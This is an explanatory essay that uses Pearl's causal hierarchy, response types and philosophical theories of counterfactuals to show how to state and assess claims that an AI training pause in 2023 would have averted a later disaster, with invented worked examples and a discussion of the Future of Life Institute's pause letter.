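# Would it have gone differently? Interventional and counterfactual readings in retrospective judgments about AI policy

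## Three kinds of causal question about a decision

"Had labs paused after that incident, the disaster would have been avoided" is a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if some past fact had been different. Its antecedent, "had labs paused", describes something that did not happen, since in the history under discussion the companies building artificial intelligence kept working. People make such claims after most serious accidents. Newspapers print them, inquiries rule on them, and courts award damages based on them. Yet people who agree about every recorded fact of a case can still disagree about whether such a claim is true.

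The sentence concerns a single incident whose ending the speaker already knows, but it is easily mistaken for two other claims. One is that labs which pause after incidents suffer fewer disasters than labs which don't. This correlation could hold only because cautious labs both pause more and build safer systems. It could also fail to hold even though pausing helps, if labs tend to pause only once they have found something alarming. The other claim is a forecast that when labs pause after an incident of this kind, disaster becomes less likely. A forecast does concern the effect of pausing, but it covers a whole class of incidents, many of which would end without disaster whatever anybody did.

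### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl arranges causal questions on a ladder with three rungs, with the correlation, the forecast and the counterfactual each on a different rung. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) gives each rung an everyday activity and a notation. Let X be the decision, either x (carrying on) or x′ (pausing), and let Y be the outcome.

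Association, or seeing, is the lowest rung. Its expressions have the form P(Y | X), the probability of an outcome among cases where the decision happened to go a certain way. We can estimate this probability from records alone, for example by counting how many labs paused and how many of those had disasters.

The next level up is intervention, or doing, which Pearl writes P(Y | do(X)). The do operator means that someone sets X to a chosen value from outside, regardless of what would normally determine it. P(disaster | do(pause)) is the share of incidents that would end in disaster if some authority made every lab pause, including the reckless ones. A randomised experiment estimates this kind of quantity because it assigns the decision by coin toss instead of leaving it to the people who would normally make it.

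The top rung is the counterfactual, or imagining, written P(Y under x′ | X = x, Y = y). This is the probability of an outcome had the decision been x′, given that the decision was in fact x and the outcome was y. For the sentence about the labs, it is the chance that there would have been no disaster had there been a pause, given that there was no pause and a disaster occurred. The facts to the right of the bar contradict the supposition to the left, which never happens on the two lower rungs. Pearl connects this rung with civil law, where a defendant is liable if, more likely than not, the injury would not have occurred but for the defendant's action.

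The three rungs can give very different numbers for the same population. In a hospital example from *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020), a quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. Only resistant patients develop a certain symptom, and doctors usually give a drug to patients who show it. The drug helps resistant patients and kills the rest. Among patients who took the drug, 74% survive, against 32% of those who did not, which makes the drug look effective. Yet if a health official gave it to everyone, 25% would survive, and if the official withheld it from everyone, 40% would. The treated patients did well because most of them were resistant. The retrospective question is how many of the patients who went without the drug and died would have been saved by it. The answer is about 2%, because nearly all of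 them lacked the resistance and the drug would have killed them too.

### Structural causal models and response types

Bareinboim and colleagues could compute all three answers because they had written down a complete structural causal model of the hospital. Such a model contains the variables of interest, here the symptom, the drug and survival, and background variables, which stand for everything outside the model that affects them. It also contains an equation for each variable of interest, which fixes its value from its direct causes and the background variables, and a probability distribution over the background variables. To represent an intervention on a variable, the analyst replaces that variable's equation with a constant and leaves every other equation unchanged.

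We can model the pause with two equations, X = f(U) and Y = g(X, V). X is the labs' decision, and U covers whatever led them to it. Y is whether disaster follows, which depends on the decision and on V. V covers all other influences on the outcome, such as how engineers built the system, who had access to it, and what an attacker happened to try. X and V together determine Y, so we need probabilities only because nobody knows V.

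Listing everything in V is impractical, but almost none of that detail matters when the decision and the outcome are both yes-or-no. Two background situations are then interchangeable if they lead to the same outcome as each other under a pause, and also without one. *Counterfactual Probabilities* (2013) gives the general method, which is to divide the background into regions, one for each function that could map the cause to the effect, and keep only the region's label. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) lists the four such functions for a binary cause and effect: the effect copies the cause, reverses it, always happens or never happens.

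Epidemiologists call the four labels response types, and *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* credits them to a 1986 paper by Sander Greenland and James Robins. *Sufficient component cause simulations* calls a person "doomed" if they will fall ill with or without some exposure, "immune" if they will stay well either way, "causal" if they will fall ill only if exposed, and "preventive" if they will fall ill only if not exposed. For a decision about pausing, plainer names are better: doomed, saved (disaster only without a pause), harmed (disaster only with one) and safe. A response type records how one case would turn out under each option. Nobody observes a whole response type, because each case happens once, under one option.

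### Two models that agree on every experiment

Suppose that disaster follows 30% of incidents of a certain kind when labs carry on and 20% when they pause. These figures are invented, and are far better than any available in practice. Here are two ways the world could produce them.

| Response type | Without a pause | With a pause | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doomed | disaster | disaster | 20% | 0% |
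| Saved | disaster | no disaster | 10% | 30% |
| Harmed | no disaster | disaster | 0% | 20% |
| Safe | no disaster | no disaster | 70% | 50% |

In model A, a pause prevents disaster in 10% of incidents and never causes one. In model B, it prevents disaster in 30% of incidents but causes one in 20%, perhaps because a careless rival catches up while the careful labs pause, or because an urgent fix is delayed. Without a pause, disaster occurs in the doomed and saved cases, which make up 30% of incidents in both models (20 + 10 in A, 0 + 30 in B). With a pause, it occurs in the doomed and harmed cases, which make up 20% in both (20 + 0 in A, 0 + 20 in B).

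Suppose an experimenter takes 2,000 such incidents and randomly assigns half of the labs to pause and the other half to carry on. Both models predict about 200 disasters in the first group and 300 in the second. Using two million incidents would make the percentages more precise but wouldn't help tell the models apart. This is because, as Wu and Wang (2026) explain in *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy*, randomisation shows how often each outcome occurs under each option, but not how the two outcomes pair up within a single case. They give the example of two groups of patients, in both of which 40% survive untreated and 60% survive with treatment. Treatment benefits 20% of the first group and harms nobody, while in the second it benefits 50% and harms 30%. Of the untreated patients who die, treatment would therefore have saved a third in the first group and five in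 six in the second.

We take the actual history to be that the labs did not pause and the disaster happened, and we assume that the labs' choice was unrelated to the incident's response type. Pearl's procedure for answering a counterfactual has three steps, which Wu and Wang list under their usual names of abduction, action and prediction.

1. **Update on what happened.** A disaster without a pause rules out the harmed and the safe types, since neither has a disaster when labs carry on. In model A that leaves the doomed (20%) and the saved (10%), so the incident was doomed with probability 2/3 and saved with probability 1/3. In model B only the saved type is left.
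2. **Change the decision.** Set X to "pause" from outside and keep the updated response type as it is. Asking what would have had to be different beforehand for the labs to choose a pause is another exercise, known as backtracking.
3. **Predict.** Read the outcome from the "with a pause" column. Doomed cases still end in disaster and saved ones do not.

A pause would have averted the disaster with probability 1/3 in model A and with certainty in model B. Pearl calls this the probability of necessity, in this case of the decision to carry on. Mixtures of the two models give every value between 1/3 and 1. A court applying the "more likely than not" standard would find against the labs if model B were true and clear them if model A were true, even though the experimental evidence would be the same in both cases.

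The updating takes one line of arithmetic with four types, but it is the hardest part in realistic models. *Chaotic and complex dynamics expose the limits of counterfactual reasoning* describes it as an inverse problem, because the model runs forward from background to outcome and the analyst has to work backward from the outcome to the backgrounds that could have produced it.

People often use one of two other numbers instead of this one. The first is the reduction in risk, 30% minus 20%, or 10 percentage points. It equals the saved share of all incidents minus the harmed share (10 − 0 in model A, 30 − 20 in model B). A lab or a regulator deciding whether to pause next time would want this figure. But it is too low in both models as a judgment about the disaster that happened, because most of the incidents it averages over did not end in disaster.

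The other number, the 80% chance of safety under a pause, is a forecast for a new incident about which nobody knows anything yet. It is more tempting than the first number because it looks like the chance that a pause would have prevented this disaster. In model A, the 80% consists of 10 points from saved cases and 70 from safe ones. We know from the disaster that this incident was not a safe case, and excluding the safe cases lowers the answer to 1/3. In model B, the 80% consists of 30 points from saved cases and 50 from safe ones, and the same exclusion raises the answer to 1. The forecast is therefore too high in model A and too low in model B, so no single correction works for both.

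Pearl assumes, as *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* points out, that a deterministic model underlies every probabilistic one. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021) describes a looser construction, in which the actual and imagined histories share certain background facts but chance operates separately in each. If they share nothing that matters, learning that disaster struck in one history doesn't help predict the other, and 80% is the right answer.

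The answer changes if the outcomes with and without a pause depend on a shared factor. Suppose half of all incidents involve a brittle system and half a sturdy one. The risk of disaster is 50% without a pause and 35% with one for the brittle system, and 10% and 5% for the sturdy system. The average risks are still 30% and 20%. After a disaster without a pause, the probability that the system was brittle is 5/6, so the chance that a pause would have averted the disaster is 5/6 × 65% + 1/6 × 95% = 70%. The same pair of experimental results is therefore consistent with answers of 33%, 70%, 80% and 100%.

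### Effects of causes and causes of effects

Statisticians describe the difference between the second and third rungs as one between the effects of causes (what an action will do) and the causes of effects (whether an action brought about something that has already happened). Dawid, Musio and Murtas (2017), in *The Probability of Causation*, illustrate the difference with the example of Ann, who has a headache and is wondering whether to take an aspirin. In a large trial on people like her, 30% recovered with aspirin and 12% without. Those two rates are all she needs from the trial to decide.

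Later, Ann has taken the aspirin and her headache has gone. Was it the aspirin? The percentages no longer describe an unknown event, since she knows that she took the aspirin and that she recovered. She still doesn't know whether one caused the other, and the trial never measured that in anybody.

The calculation for models A and B assumed that the choice was unrelated to the response type, and Ann's case also calls that assumption into question. An onlooker who sees Ann take the aspirin may infer that her headache is bad, and that she is therefore less likely to recover than the people in the trial. Ann already knew how bad it was. Likewise, a lab that carried on after an incident may have been careless, or may have had private evidence that the danger was slight. Either way, the decision provides information about the case, so results from labs that paused or carried on at random no longer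 apply to it exactly.

Dawid and Musio divide questions about a single case more finely, into four. Transferred from their patient to a lab, they run as follows:

- **Forecasting:** the lab has carried on after an incident. Is a disaster likely?
- **Backcasting:** a disaster has happened. Had the lab paused beforehand?
- **Decision:** an incident has just happened. Should the lab pause?
- **Attribution:** the lab carried on and a disaster followed. Did it follow because the lab carried on?

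People confuse backcasting with attribution because both work backward from a known outcome. Bayes's theorem handles backcasting well. Given the risk of disaster under each option and how often labs pause, it gives the probability that this lab had paused. But it can only establish that a suspected cause was present, which everyone already knows in an attribution question. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) traces the confusion to Laplace, who introduced the theorem as a way to find the probabilities of causes. It contrasts him with John Stuart Mill, who warned in 1843 that finding out what a cause will do is generally much easier than finding out what produced a given effect.

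Courts have had to apply this distinction. More than three thousand women sued Pfizer, claiming that its cholesterol drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. As Dawid and Musio recount, the plaintiffs had to show first that Lipitor can cause diabetes and then that it had done so in the particular women chosen as test cases. The court found the general claim arguable only for the highest dose, 80mg, and the specific claim unproven in both test cases. Similarly, good evidence that pauses reduce disasters would support the general claim that a pause can prevent a disaster, but would not establish that one would have prevented a particular disaster.

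Dawid and Musio go further than Pearl and argue that studying the effects of causes requires no counterfactuals. Someone choosing a policy only needs to compare two forecasts. Only attribution requires an analyst to imagine a different version of a past case, and they hold that this always introduces some arbitrariness, which more knowledge of the case can reduce but not in general remove. Pearl's followers would dispute the claim that the effects of causes can be studied without counterfactuals. The claim about arbitrariness is hard to reject, and a theorem from Pearl's school supports it.

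### What experiments leave open

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that models like A and B are typical. By their Causal Hierarchy Theorem, if someone drew a structural causal model at random from any smooth distribution over such models, the probability that its experimental results would settle all of its counterfactuals is zero. The probability that observations would settle all of its experimental results is also zero. The exceptions are very special cases, such as a model in which the outcome simply copies the decision, with no influence from the background, so experiments settle every counterfactual.

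Their example of the gap between the upper two rungs is starker than the pause. In one model, a treatment does nothing, and half of the patients survive regardless. In the other, half survive only if treated and the other half only if untreated. Under either model, a trial would find 50% survival in both arms and so show no effect. But a patient who took the treatment and died would certainly have died without it in the first model, and would certainly have lived without it in the second. A policy with no average effect may therefore still have determined the outcome in every case.

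The theorem shows that experiments alone cannot answer every counterfactual question, but individual counterfactuals can still be identifiable, meaning that the available data and the stated assumptions determine them. *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2012) gives a procedure for finding out which ones are. For example, the probability that labs that carried on would have suffered a disaster if they had paused is identifiable when the decision has only two options, because simple algebra recovers it from experiments and records together. If we also condition on those labs having suffered a disaster, this method generally fails. Likewise, no experiment can measure what share of the deaths among treated people would not have happened without the treatment, because nobody can both give the treatment to a person and withhold it from them. To prove that a quantity cannot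 be identified from experiments, Shpitser and Pearl construct two models that share every experimental result but give different values for the quantity, as A and B do for the pause.

Two recent papers qualify this picture. Emadi (2026), in *The Causal Description Gap*, measures the missing information in bits. For some systems of n yes-or-no variables, knowing the result of every experiment that forces variables to fixed values still leaves a gap that grows in proportion to n, and in one construction to n². Emadi built these systems to make the gap large, so they are poor evidence about ordinary cases, but they show that the gap need not shrink as a model gets more detailed. By contrast, *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) describes counterfactual randomisation, an unusual kind of experiment in which the experimenter changes the value that one downstream process receives while another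 still receives the original. The experimenter can then sample some counterfactual distributions directly, but only by stepping in while the case is still running, so the method is no use for investigating a disaster that is over.

The rest has to come from an assumption about how the outcomes pair up. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) proposes keeping that assumption separate from everything experiments can test, and calls the choice of it arbitrary and unfalsifiable. In the pause example, experiments can test the 30% and the 20%, and the only remaining choice is the share of incidents in which a pause would have backfired. Model A sets that share at zero and model B sets it at 20%. "Arbitrary" seems too strong a word for this choice, because Dawid and colleagues show that information about the inner workings of a causal process can narrow the answer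 even when no experiment settles it. An investigator can at least ask how a pause might have led to disaster, and whether that was possible at the time.

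## Stating the claim precisely enough to assess

In Models A and B, a pause either happens or does not. Real pauses take many forms, as do the disasters that people say a pause would have averted. Nobody can check such a claim without knowing which pause and which disaster it refers to.

The best-known call for a pause is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter that more than 30,000 people signed. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale technological risks, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The labs did not pause, and a year later Aguirre (2024) wrote for the institute in *The Pause Letter* that "if anything they have sped up". "Had labs paused in 2023" is therefore contrary to fact, and we can use the open letter to specify what the pause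 might have been.

### Which outcome

In *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, the political scientist Jack Levy (2015) discusses the claim that the First World War would not have happened if nobody had assassinated Archduke Franz Ferdinand. "No war" could mean no local war between Austria-Hungary and Serbia, or no world war. It could also mean no war in the summer of 1914, or none for several years. A historian who thinks the great powers would have found another reason to fight by 1916 can accept the claim about 1914 but not the one about the longer period.

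In a claim about an AI accident, the outcome could be that exact event, any event of its kind before some date, or the same event later. The exact event is too easy to avert. Almost any change to the labs' schedules in 2023 would have meant different models running on different days in 2026. A particular breach that year, such as the one at the model-hosting company Hugging Face, would therefore probably not have happened exactly as it did. A pause deserves no special credit for that, since a chip shortage could have had the same effect.

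A claim about all events of a kind needs an end date, because a pause may only delay them. Suppose a six-month pause would have delayed everything by six months, moving an accident from March to September. The pause would have averted the accident if we count only until June, but not if we count until December. The delay could still be valuable if people used the time to fix whatever caused the accident, but then the claim depends on that work and should include it. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, an account of a 2023 debate among people who all considered AI dangerous, most participants thought any pause would have to end eventually.

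The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) dismisses the 2023 letter on the grounds that three years later "humans are still around" and unemployment is only 4.3%. This is a good answer to the claim that only a pause in 2023 could prevent human extinction by 2026. But the letter's warnings had no dates, and they covered propaganda and lost jobs as well as loss of control. We can learn little from our survival until 2026 about whether a pause would have prevented a particular accident or made a catastrophe in the 2030s less likely. Because the warnings had no dates, the letter's supporters could also cite almost any later harm as one they had warned about.

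### Which act, and what happens instead

The letter leaves open most of what we would need to know about the pause:

- Who had to pause? The institute addressed "all AI labs" in one sentence and "all key actors" in the next, and gave no names.
- When? The pause was to begin "immediately", but the institute didn't mention training runs already under way.
- For how long? Six months was a minimum. The government moratorium that the institute wanted as a fallback had no stated length.
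- How wide was it? The letter contains no measure of power. In the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), which appeared nine days later, the limit became models "larger than GPT-4", perhaps with a threshold for computation, but without a number. An efficient model can be more powerful without being larger.
- How would anyone enforce it? The pause had to be "public and verifiable", but the institute didn't explain who would verify it or how.

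The Future of Life Institute was clearer about what labs should do during the pause. It wanted them to write shared safety protocols with independent experts, submit to outside audits, and make existing systems safer. But it conceded that the coordination it hoped for would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". It is unclear whether the labs would have resumed training or waited if the six months had ended with the protocols half written. A 2026 commentary from the National University of Singapore makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's recent call for a pause, which gave no criteria for ending it.

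These details matter because different pauses could have had opposite effects. Astral Codex Ten reports that many people thought a six-month halt alone would achieve nothing, since labs needed longer than that to prepare their next big training run anyway. It could even do harm, because chips would keep improving during the halt and AI might then advance in one sudden jump (the "compute overhang" argument). The labs that cared most about safety would also be the most likely to comply and lose ground. Some participants preferred to pause just before AI became dangerous, when safety researchers would have better models to study. Others wanted a pause until a regulator was ready, or a total stop. The organisers couldn't find anyone to defend the simple six-month version, although many participants had signed the letter. One participant, David Manheim, concluded that many opponents were against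 something different from what supporters had in mind.

Epidemiologists know this as the problem of multiple versions of a treatment. *Methods in causal inference. Part 2* gives the example of weight loss, which can come from exercise, dieting, cancer or amputation. These affect health very differently, so "the effect of weight loss" depends on how people happened to lose the weight. The epidemiologist Miguel Hernán argues that even "what is the effect of obesity on mortality?" is not a good scientific question. The assumption at stake is consistency, which holds that a patient who received a treatment had the outcome they would have had if someone had assigned them that treatment. *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes* explains that when consistency fails, analysts compare different treatments that share a label.

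The same can happen with pauses. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the risk of disaster after an incident is 30% without a pause, 10% if every lab pauses and 40% if only the careful labs do. If every lab takes part in a third of pauses and only the careful labs take part in the rest, the average risk with a pause is also 30%, so pausing appears to have no effect. According to Fudan University, Anthropic acknowledged in its 2026 proposal that a pause by a single lab would accomplish much less than a coordinated one.

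Writers on causal inference disagree about how precisely an intervention must be specified. Broadbent, Vandenbroucke and Pearce (2016), in *Authors’ Reply to*, complain that epidemiologists who demand "well-defined" interventions never make clear what that means. *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* goes further, using structural causal models, and treats causal relations as real whether or not anyone can intervene on the cause. In reply to critics, *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology* defends a more modest requirement, that an intervention should be specific but need not be feasible. On that view, we can ask what a worldwide AI pause in 2023 would have done even if no government would have agreed to one.

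*Toward New Directions in Human Biology* allows versions of a treatment to differ as long as the differences don't meaningfully change its effect. An investigator can therefore stop specifying a pause in more detail once the remaining choices wouldn't change the answer. Further detail would make the scenario less likely because, as Levy points out, the probability of a chain of events is the product of the probabilities of its steps. Five steps that each have an 80% chance, given the ones before, have only a 33% chance of all happening.

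Imagine an accident in June 2026 involving a model trained with far more computation than GPT-4. Someone who says that it would have been avoided "had labs paused in 2023" could mean any of these:

1. Had every lab able to exceed GPT-4's training computation refrained from doing so from April to September 2023, and otherwise kept to its plans, no accident of this kind would have happened by the end of 2026.
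2. Had those labs spent the six months writing shared safety rules, and resumed only once outside auditors had confirmed that they followed them, an accident of this kind would probably not have happened by the end of 2026.
3. Had governments banned all training above GPT-4's computation from April 2023 to the end of 2026, and had everyone obeyed, this accident would not have happened in 2026.

The first claim is probably false. If the labs weren't ready to start training, the halt would have changed nothing, and if it delayed everything by six months, the accident would have happened in December. The second depends on whether the safety rules would have dealt with whatever caused the accident, which an investigator can look into. The third is true almost by definition, because the model would not have existed. But it leaves open whether a similar accident would have happened in 2027, or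 whether a more efficient model below the limit could have caused one sooner.

### Tetlock and Belkin's criteria

Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin, who study world politics, published six criteria for judging historical counterfactuals in 1996. *Clarity* means stating the antecedent and its supposed consequence exactly. *Logical consistency*, or cotenability, requires the principles linking the two to be compatible with each other and with the antecedent. *Historical consistency* means changing as few established facts as possible. *Theoretical consistency* and *statistical consistency* require the linking principles to agree with well-established theories and statistical patterns. *Projectability* requires those principles to have testable implications for other cases. For instance, if a claim about the 2023 pause relies on the idea that labs do more safety work when they have more time,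 then other delays should also have led to more safety work.

Cotenability is the least obvious of the six. The economic historian Robert Fogel argued that without railways the American economy would have grown only slightly more slowly in the nineteenth century. He supported this partly by suggesting that Americans would have invented the car engine earlier. Jon Elster objected that any theory of innovation that predicts cars fifty years earlier should also predict railways. A similar problem arises if someone imagines labs pausing because they have become much more cautious, but assumes they would resume as recklessly as before.

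*Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals* (University of Turku, 2020), a commentary on the criteria, suggests that this requirement is too strict if it means that our theories must allow the antecedent to come about. We can ask what would have happened if a car had hit a wall at 40 km/h instead of 100 without explaining why it was slower, much as the do operator sets a variable regardless of its usual causes. The rule about changing few facts isn't universal either, since a far-fetched change can still reveal a cause. The rule is useful mainly because we rarely have comparable cases for far-fetched changes.

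Tetlock and Belkin worried that each school of thought could produce counterfactuals to support its own views. The University of Turku commentary presents this as a useful way to map many possible histories, but someone deciding whether a lab's choice caused an accident has to choose among those histories. People who expect a compute overhang and people who expect useful safety research can disagree about the same pause even when both sides satisfy the criteria. The criteria are better for exposing incoherent claims than for settling such disagreements.

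### Would, probably would and might

Alan Hájek's *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals* sets out the standard philosophical theory, from Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis. Roughly, "had labs paused, there would have been no disaster" is true if there is no disaster in the possible histories most similar to ours in which labs pause. Stalnaker's version uses a single most similar history, so either there would have been no disaster had labs paused, or there would still have been one. If several histories are tied for most similar, he leaves it undetermined which of these two statements is true. Lewis counts all the tied histories, and if they end differently, both statements are false.

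Lewis and Stalnaker also disagree about "might". For Lewis, "the disaster might have happened anyway" is true exactly when "a pause would have prevented it" is false. For Stalnaker, and later Keith DeRose, "it might have happened anyway" means roughly "for all I know, it would have". On this reading, the "might" and "would" statements can both be true. It would still be odd to assert both, because in DeRose's view people who assert something present themselves as knowing it.

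Hájek's *Most Counterfactuals are False* argues from the tension between "would" and "might" that most ordinary counterfactuals are false, including "if I were to jump, I would come down". On this view, if a coin is never tossed, it is false that it would have landed heads, because it might have landed tails. This holds even if the chance of tails is only one in a million. If a very high chance of heads were enough to show that the coin would land heads, then each of 100 million tosses would land heads, and so all of them would. But the chance of 100 million heads in a row is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, so by the same rule they would not all land heads. Hájek extends the argument to most ordinary counterfactuals because quantum mechanics makes almost everything slightly chancy.

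Hájek has another argument, which doesn't depend on chance. Suppose a fragile glass has one tough spot. He argues that "if someone struck it, it would break" is false, because they might strike the tough spot. The antecedent is unspecific, since it leaves open where the glass is struck. *Unspecific antecedents* gives a related example: "if Bob had wine, his medication would cause a severe reaction" seems to imply that it would cause one if he had red wine. Likewise, anyone who says that a pause would have prevented a disaster seems committed to saying that a pause by the careful labs alone would have prevented it.

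Contextualists reply that in ordinary conversation we properly ignore bizarre possibilities, so the sentence about jumping is true there. Hájek answers that the chance existed whether or not anyone was thinking about it. Others say that such counterfactuals are neither true nor false, but Hájek points out that this still leaves most of them untrue. He also argues, against DeRose, that if we can't rule out the "might", we don't know the "would" and so shouldn't assert it. Stefánsson (2017) instead proposes that there are basic, unobservable facts about what would have happened. The response types in models A and B need something similar, since an incident counts as "saved" only if there is a fact about how it would have ended with a pause.

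An inquiry into whether a pause would have prevented a disaster has to assess the chance that the disaster would have happened anyway. It can't ignore that chance as it could the chance that someone who jumps won't come down. Contextualism therefore gives little support to an unqualified "would" in such a case, and on Stefánsson's view the claim could be true even if no one could establish it. "Might have been avoided" is too weak, since it is true of almost any disaster.

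Stating a probability avoids most of this dispute. "With a pause, there would have been an 80% chance of no disaster" is compatible with "the disaster might have happened anyway". Hájek accepts that counterfactuals of this kind can be true, and gives the example that if Shakespeare had not written *Hamlet*, very probably nobody else would have. But a vague antecedent may not fix a single chance, so it is often more honest to give a range than a single figure. Even a fair coin, for example, might not have a 50% chance of heads if someone drops it feebly from an inch above the ground.

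We also have to specify which probability we mean. Hájek (2014) distinguishes the probability that a counterfactual is true from the probability of its consequent given its antecedent. In model A, the first was 1/3 after the disaster and the second was 80%, so "a pause would probably have prevented it" is false if "probably" refers to the first and true if it refers to the second.

Here is the second claim about the imagined accident, with every choice filled in:

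| Part of the claim | Entry |
|---|---|
| What happened | No pause in 2023; the accident in June 2026 |
| Outcome | No accident of the same kind by 31 December 2026 |
| Who pauses | Every lab, in any country, able to exceed GPT-4's training computation in April 2023 |
| When and how long | From 1 April 2023 for six months, and longer for any lab that fails its audit |
| What stops | New and current training runs above GPT-4's computation; smaller runs and existing products continue |
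| Compliance | Complete, with outside inspectors checking computer use |
| What happens instead | The labs write shared safety rules and follow them after the pause |
| Strength | More than 50% probable, given both that there was no pause and that the accident happened |
| What would count against it | Evidence that the accident had a cause which the safety rules would not have addressed |

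## Building the alternative history: what changes and what stays fixed

We can now specify who would have paused, when and for how long, but we haven't explained why labs that in fact carried on would have stopped. Whatever led them to pause might also have changed what other people did, so whether the pause would have prevented a disaster could depend on the reason for it.

### The quiet warning

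Suppose that a loud public warning about an AI system would have made the labs pause and the government restrict access to the system. Both steps together would have prevented a disaster, but neither would have helped alone. In fact the warning was quiet, neither the labs nor the government acted, and disaster followed. If the labs had paused, would the disaster have been avoided?

Someone could answer no, because the warning was quiet. The government would still have done nothing, and a pause alone would have been useless. Someone else could answer yes, because these labs pause only after loud warnings. If they had paused, the warning must have been loud, and the government would have acted too.

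Both people accept the same facts and the same causal model. Let W be 1 if the warning is loud, L be 1 if the labs pause, G be 1 if the government acts, and S be 1 if there is no disaster. The equations are L = W, G = W and S = L × G, and in fact all four variables were 0. The person who answers "no" uses Pearl's intervention, which replaces L = W with L = 1 and leaves W at 0, so G and S stay at 0. The person who answers "yes" uses backtracking, which keeps every equation and changes W to 1, because the equations allow L to be 1 only if W is 1. G and S then become 1 as well.

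*Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022) points out that to imagine a different event in a deterministic model, we have to break a law or change the background conditions. The paper illustrates the choice with Pearl's example of a firing squad, in which a court orders an execution, the captain signals, and two riflemen fire. Either shot would kill the prisoner. If one rifleman had not fired, the prisoner would still be dead on the surgical reading, which breaks the law that this rifleman fires on the signal but leaves the other to fire as before. The prisoner would be alive on the backtracking reading, which keeps the laws and changes the background conditions, so that the court never ordered the execution.

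### A late, small departure

David Lewis thought that when we consider what would have happened, we normally keep the earlier past as it was. In *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow* (1979), he borrows a story about Jim and Jack, who quarrelled yesterday. Jack is still furious, so if Jim asked him for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is too proud to ask for help after a quarrel. If he did ask, there would have to have been no quarrel, and then Jack would help. Lewis accepts each conclusion in its own context, but regards the refusal as the standard reading, to which people soon return. The phrase "would have to have been" is often a sign that someone is backtracking, or changing the earlier past to fit the supposition.

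On the standard reading, history runs exactly as it did until shortly before the supposed event. Then a tiny breach of natural law, which Lewis calls a miracle, causes the event. A few extra neurons might fire in someone's brain, for example. Afterwards the laws operate as usual. The breach is tiny so that the event happens with as little other disturbance as possible.

Critics thought that this theory gave the wrong result for "if Nixon had pressed the nuclear button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust". If the signal had failed in the wire, the world would have stayed much more like ours than after a nuclear war, so the theory seemed to imply that there would have been no war. Lewis replied by ranking the kinds of similarity. Avoiding large and varied breaches of the laws of nature matters most, then matching actual history perfectly for as long as possible, then avoiding even small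 breaches. Rough resemblance counts for little or nothing. The history with the war needs only one small breach. Stopping the signal needs a second, and it doesn't restore a perfect match with our history, because there are still fingerprints on the button and a shaken president. Removing every trace would take a large breach.

An imagined history is therefore no more plausible for ending up like ours. Someone who thinks that AI development would soon have returned to its old course after a pause needs to explain what would have brought it back, such as cheaper chips.

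Elga argues in *Statistical mechanics and the asymmetry of counterfactual dependence* that Lewis's ranking often fails to keep the past fixed, because of how irreversible physical processes behave. An investigator can avoid this problem by stipulating that nothing changes until a short transition before the decision. Lewis thought such a rule worked well for ordinary suppositions about a particular time but was too rigid for a general theory.

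### Why a decision needs a lead-in

*Counterfactuals and temporal direction* (Bennett, 1984) shows why an alternative history needs a transition. Suppose that Adlai Stevenson, who lost the 1952 American election to Dwight Eisenhower, had been president in February 1953. If everything before February had stayed the same, Eisenhower would have taken office in January and Stevenson would have replaced him within weeks. Stevenson's obituaries could then have called him "Eisenhower's liberal successor". This is absurd, because Stevenson would have become president by winning the election. The example refutes one of Frank Jackson's theories, which allows no transition. Lewis's theory avoids the problem because a small departure from actual history could make Stevenson president only if it happened before the election.

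A careless intervention on a causal model can go wrong in the same way. Suppose we make every lab pause on 1 April 2023 and change nothing earlier. Then by 31 March nobody has negotiated or announced anything, and no lab has hurried to start a training run before the deadline. A real worldwide pause would have taken weeks of talks, which could have changed what the labs did. So we should intervene earlier, for example by supposing that the labs reached an agreement in February.

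The need for a lead-in can make the two readings harder to tell apart. One chief executive's change of mind might be enough for one lab to pause, but six labs pausing in the same week requires either six changes of mind or one earlier event that causes them all, such as a louder warning. Lewis's ranking may favour the louder warning, because he cares more about avoiding large breaches than about preserving the actual past. In that case the government acts too. But it is unclear whether six similar changes of mind amount to a large breach, since Bennett reports that Lewis came to define large breaches by their variety instead of their spread.

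Lewis's preference for late departures can also mislead. In an example Bennett credits to John Pollock, a coat left in a cloakroom overnight was still there at noon. If it had been gone by then, a thief could equally well have taken it the night before or that morning. Lewis's ranking favours the morning theft because it preserves more of the actual past. Likewise, an investigator shouldn't assume that the labs would have decided to pause at the last minute if an earlier decision was just as likely.

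Bennett doesn't think cases like the quarrel make backward reasoning dangerous. He thinks we get contradictory answers only because we consider Jack's anger in one and Jim's pride in the other. His own theory started from the moment of the supposed event and applied the laws forward and backward in time. In 2011 he called that theory certainly false. His diagnosis of the quarrel is still useful, because people who argue about a pause often change which facts they hold fixed partway through.

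### Backtracking step by step

Pearl's method gives the actual and imagined histories the same background and changes an equation. Von Kügelgen and colleagues' method gives them the same equations and changes the background. The analyst must first supply something that Pearl's method doesn't require, a probability for each imagined background u* given the actual background u, written P_B(u* | u). It will usually favour backgrounds close to the actual one. There are then three steps:

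1. Multiply the probability of each actual background, P(u), by P_B(u* | u) to get a probability for every pair. Keep only the pairs in which u leads to what happened and u* leads to the antecedent, then rescale their probabilities to add up to 1.
2. Add up the probabilities of the pairs that share the same u*, which leaves one probability for each imagined background.
3. Run the unchanged equations from each u* to find the outcome.

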